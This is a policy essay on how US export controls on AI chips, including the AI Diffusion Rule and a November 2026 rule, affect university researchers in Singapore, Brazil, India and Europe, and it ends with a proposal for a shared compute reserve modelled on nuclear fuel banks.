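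Most academics work with very few chips. In 2024 Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions. Most could use between one and eight GPUs for a few days at a time, and only about a tenth had access to H100s. The sample is small, but even well-known American universities have modest clusters, such as the one of 300 H100s that Princeton announced in 2024. Researchers can still train some models on a few chips. Khandelwal and colleagues retrained a billion-parameter model on four GPUs in 18 days, whereas its original developers had used 64 GPUs for three days.

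National machines are much larger. The table shows how the rules would apply if each machine were ordered new within a single year. Several use Nvidia's GH200, which combines a general-purpose processor with a GPU that has about the same TPP as an H100.

| Machine | AI chips (about) | Aggregate TPP | Under the AI Diffusion Rule | Licence needed because of the destination since November 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
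| ASPIRE 2A+, Singapore | 320 | 5.1 million | Small-order exception | Yes |
| Santos Dumont, Brazil | 390 | 6.2 million | Small-order exception | Yes |
| Helios, Poland | 440 | 7.0 million | Small-order exception | No |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,450 | 86 million | No licence, only a certificate | No |
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,750 | 170 million | Licence | No |
| IndiaAI programme, India | 38,000 | 600 million | Licence for large orders | No |

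Helios would have needed no licence, but the supplier would have had to notify BIS in advance. Alps would have needed a licence and used up more than a fifth of Switzerland's three-year allocation. Swiss universities trained an open model with 70 billion parameters on Alps in 2025, so the rule would have affected serious AI research as well as commercial data centres.

India comes closest to the cap. Its government pays private companies to rent out chips to researchers and start-ups for about 65 rupees an hour, well under a dollar. If all 38,000 chips in this programme matched the H100, they would equal about three quarters of India's allocation of 50,000. In February 2026 the government announced another 20,000, which would bring the total to 58,000 and exceed the allocation before any commercial buyer had received a chip. India could have negotiated a larger allocation, and some of the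 companies could have used the small-order exception or sought approval as operators. But its researchers would have been competing with its cloud companies for what was left.

A buyer's headquarters could have mattered in Europe too. On a strict reading, the supplier of JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich with about 24,000 GH200s, might have needed a licence. Germany was in the top tier, but the EU body that bought the machine, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, has its headquarters in Luxembourg, which was in the middle tier.

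Once JUPITER was running, Polish or Greek scientists could have used it almost without limit. The rule restricted training by outsiders at 10²⁶ operations, which would take the machine about seven weeks at full speed.

### Owning chips, renting them and working with technology

The rules restrict ownership most. Holland & Knight note that BIS abolished the small-order exception in November 2026. This hardly matters in Poland or Switzerland, where buyers no longer need a licence because of their location, but it matters a great deal in the five newly listed countries. Under the old rule, a university in São Paulo could have bought up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Now its supplier needs one for even a single H100, unless another exception applies.

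Under the rules, a laboratory in Hanoi now has a better chance of approval than one in Singapore. BIS still presumes approval for Vietnam's group of countries, as A&O Shearman report, but it judges applications for Singapore case by case. It might approve both just as readily in practice.

Renting is much easier. The new end-user test applies to compute supplied to companies from Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, so the National University of Singapore can rent as many chips as it can afford for its own work. But its suppliers may have fewer chips to offer. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* describes a two-tier market in which Singaporean operators need licences while Amazon, Microsoft and Google are exempt. It also says data centres there are likely to audit who owns their clients. That should be a formality for a public university, but less so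 for a start-up with foreign investors.

A third kind of access concerns knowledge. US law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national, even in a laboratory in California, as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, the text of the regulation as of June 2026, exempts deemed exports from the section's licence requirements for AI chips and the technology behind them. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced no change to that exemption in its summary of the November rule.

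The exemption dates from the first controls. According to *New Export Control Rules Target China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, a legal analysis of the October 2022 rules, it covers telling a foreign person in the United States how to develop such chips. Weaker anti-terrorism controls on some lesser chips and computers apply to foreign nationals, but only if they receive more information than they could already lawfully see. In any case, someone who only runs programs on an H100 learns nothing about how to make one, and research that scientists intend to publish is generally outside the export rules.

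The rules are stricter for other technologies. According to the eCFR, the exemption for gate-all-around transistor designs, the newest type, does not cover people whose most recent citizenship or permanent residence is in a D:1 or D:5 country. A Chinese engineer in an American chip-design laboratory can therefore face limits that a Chinese colleague training language models does not.

The AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights was also stricter, exempting only permanent regular employees of organisations headquartered in top-tier countries. A visiting student from Brazil could have used an American university's chips but probably could not have received a copy of controlled weights.

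### A researcher in Singapore or Brazil

A doctoral student in either country doesn't need a licence to rent eight H100s from an American cloud company, use chips already installed at a university, or buy a gaming card with a TPP below 4,800. The November rule affects these students when their institution wants to buy new hardware, or when a local company they rent from can't get it.

Renting chips through the cloud cannot fully replace owning them. Hospitals may be unable to send patient records abroad, and a Brazilian grant paid in reais buys less cloud time whenever the currency falls. Owning is also cheaper for a group that keeps its chips busy. The Earthmade indictment gives a price of roughly $35,000 per H100, server included. That would pay for 14,000 hours of rental at $2.50 an hour, or about 19 months of continuous use. Electricity and staff costs would lengthen the time needed to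 break even, but many university clusters run for five years.

So far, governments have argued mainly on behalf of business. Two Singaporean ministries said in a joint statement that they were exploring "trusted access for Singapore companies", according to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. An exemption for universities would be an easier request, because a public university has a known owner and a fixed address. Washington would seem to lose little by granting one for a few hundred chips.

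### Do small-order exceptions protect science?

An exception for 1,700 H100s is generous for the typical academic. It is more than 200 times the eight GPUs at the top of the usual range in Khandelwal's survey, and it would have covered the national machines in Singapore, Brazil and Poland. Money limits most academics more than licensing does. Training the 200-billion-parameter model from the earlier example takes about 3.4 million H100-hours at full speed, which would cost over $8 million at $2.50 an hour, and perhaps twice that in practice. Few university departments in any country could afford that, even if there were no export controls. A tighter supply of chips could, however, raise the price.

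But an exception can be less useful than its limit suggests. Universities often buy small systems from a local reseller after a public tender, and the AI Diffusion Rule's exception would not have covered those purchases. A national research council's thirty institutes might also have had to share one allowance.

Paperwork adds proportionally more to the cost of small orders, because much of it is the same for eight chips as for 20,000. If checking a buyer costs $10,000, that adds 5 per cent to the price of eight H100s at $25,000 each, but only 0.002 per cent to the price of 20,000. A supplier may therefore decline a small order from, say, a laboratory in Recife.

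Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) makes the most detailed case against relying on such exceptions. It predicts that under the withdrawn draft of March 2026, even the smallest buyers would have had to show a business record from before October 2022, explain where their money came from, and possibly let the US government track the chips' location. If a chip left its approved site, a research institute could have lost its exemption, and companies servicing the chip could have faced penalties.

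Much of this is conjecture, and a Chinese university has some reason to stress how intrusive American rules are. Most universities could also pass those checks easily, but a privately funded laboratory founded in 2024 might not, and new laboratories do a good deal of AI research.

Licensing delays are a more ordinary problem. Reuters reported in August 2025 that BIS had taken an average of 38 days to process a licence application in fiscal year 2023, but had since built up its worst backlog in more than thirty years. A 38-day wait is tolerable for a supercomputer that takes years to plan, but a six-month wait would take up a sixth of a three-year grant.

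The rule on linked data centres should worry researchers less than it may seem, because BIS adds sites together only to measure the compute available to companies from Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. Ten Brazilian universities that pool their clusters for their own use, for example, do not come closer to any limit.

Joint work with Chinese companies is riskier because, Holland & Knight report, BIS also counts compute used by anyone "participating in the training" of models for them. If a Chinese firm pays a Singaporean laboratory to help train a model, and the work involves access to more than 758 H100s, the laboratory's data centre could fall under the control. Few academic projects are that large, but a cautious data centre operator might refuse smaller ones too.

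### Safety research and independent testing

Much AI safety research needs only a few chips. Researchers who study how a published model works internally, or how easily someone can remove its safeguards, can often work on one eight-chip server. Needing a case-by-case licence to buy that server in Singapore is therefore mostly a nuisance, which researchers can avoid by renting instead.

Testing an unpublished model requires the developer's cooperation as well as chips. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS would probably have refused to let an American developer send the weights of its most advanced model to Kenya or Singapore, which belong to the international network of AI safety institutes but were in the rule's middle tier. Both countries could still have tested the model over the internet, which is enough to find out whether it will answer dangerous questions but not to examine its internal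 calculations. Since November, no such export control has applied, and developers decide what access to give.

The November rule has no exemption for safety work. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to rank videos can be exempt, but one that rents them to test whether its models would help someone make a virus cannot. BIS could hardly verify that a customer was only running safety tests, but it exempted recommender systems despite the same difficulty. BIS may approve a licence for safety tests, though it has not said it would.

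### Compute in return for compliance

Some proposals would give countries compute for research and public services if they accept checks on their chips, an exchange like the one in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. BIS used similar reasoning in the AI Diffusion Rule, which listed better health care, climate modelling and personal tutoring among the benefits approved foreign users could gain.

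Egan proposes separate agreements with Brazil and India, which she regards as ambitious technology powers that Washington could draw closer. She would supply partners with compute below the frontier and help them obtain useful AI applications, so that they have less reason to build the largest clusters themselves. She also recommends privacy technology to ease fears about depending on foreign machines. This plan would do more for a health ministry that wants software to read X-rays than for a Brazilian computer scientist who wants to find out how to train better models.

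The US government has mostly offered to sell AI technology to foreign buyers rather than share computing power with foreign researchers. According to Fudan University, the Commerce Department invited groups of companies in 2026 to propose export packages of chips, models, security and applications through the American AI Exports Program. The government's main scheme for sharing compute with academics, the National AI Research Resource pilot, is for researchers based in the United States.

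Supplier states kept the scientific side of the nuclear bargain fairly well. After President Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace in 1953, the United States helped dozens of countries build research reactors, and more than 50 countries operate one today. The International Atomic Energy Agency still trains scientists and helps hospitals in poorer countries set up radiotherapy.

Countries that fell out with a supplier did worse. In 1963 the United States agreed to fuel India's Tarapur power station for 30 years. After India's nuclear test, Congress passed a law in 1978 that required safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities, and the deliveries stopped. France took over the supply in the 1980s. Iran, unlike India, had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but after the 1979 revolution the United States also stopped fuelling the research reactor it had built in Tehran. Iranian officials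 have cited the cutoff ever since as a reason to enrich their own uranium.

Governments later tried to make supply more dependable. Since 2019 the IAEA has owned a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, from which a member in good standing can buy if its normal supply fails for political reasons. No country has yet had to use it.

A reserve of compute for research would be affordable. Five thousand H100s could give 1,000 research groups five chips each around the clock, a number within the range most academics in Khandelwal's survey had. At $35,000 per chip, the hardware would cost $175 million, or $35 million a year over five years. Electricity would add about $5 million a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. But unlike uranium, which keeps for decades, the chips would need replacing every few years, and the reserve's sponsors would have to pay for new ones and get export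 permission each time.

Remote access is easy to cut off when a customer breaks the rules, but this also means a government could cut off a whole country's researchers in an afternoon. Chips that a university owns would keep working through a dispute like those over Tarapur and Tehran, so there would still be a case for letting universities in Singapore and Brazil buy some of their own, even with a well-run reserve.
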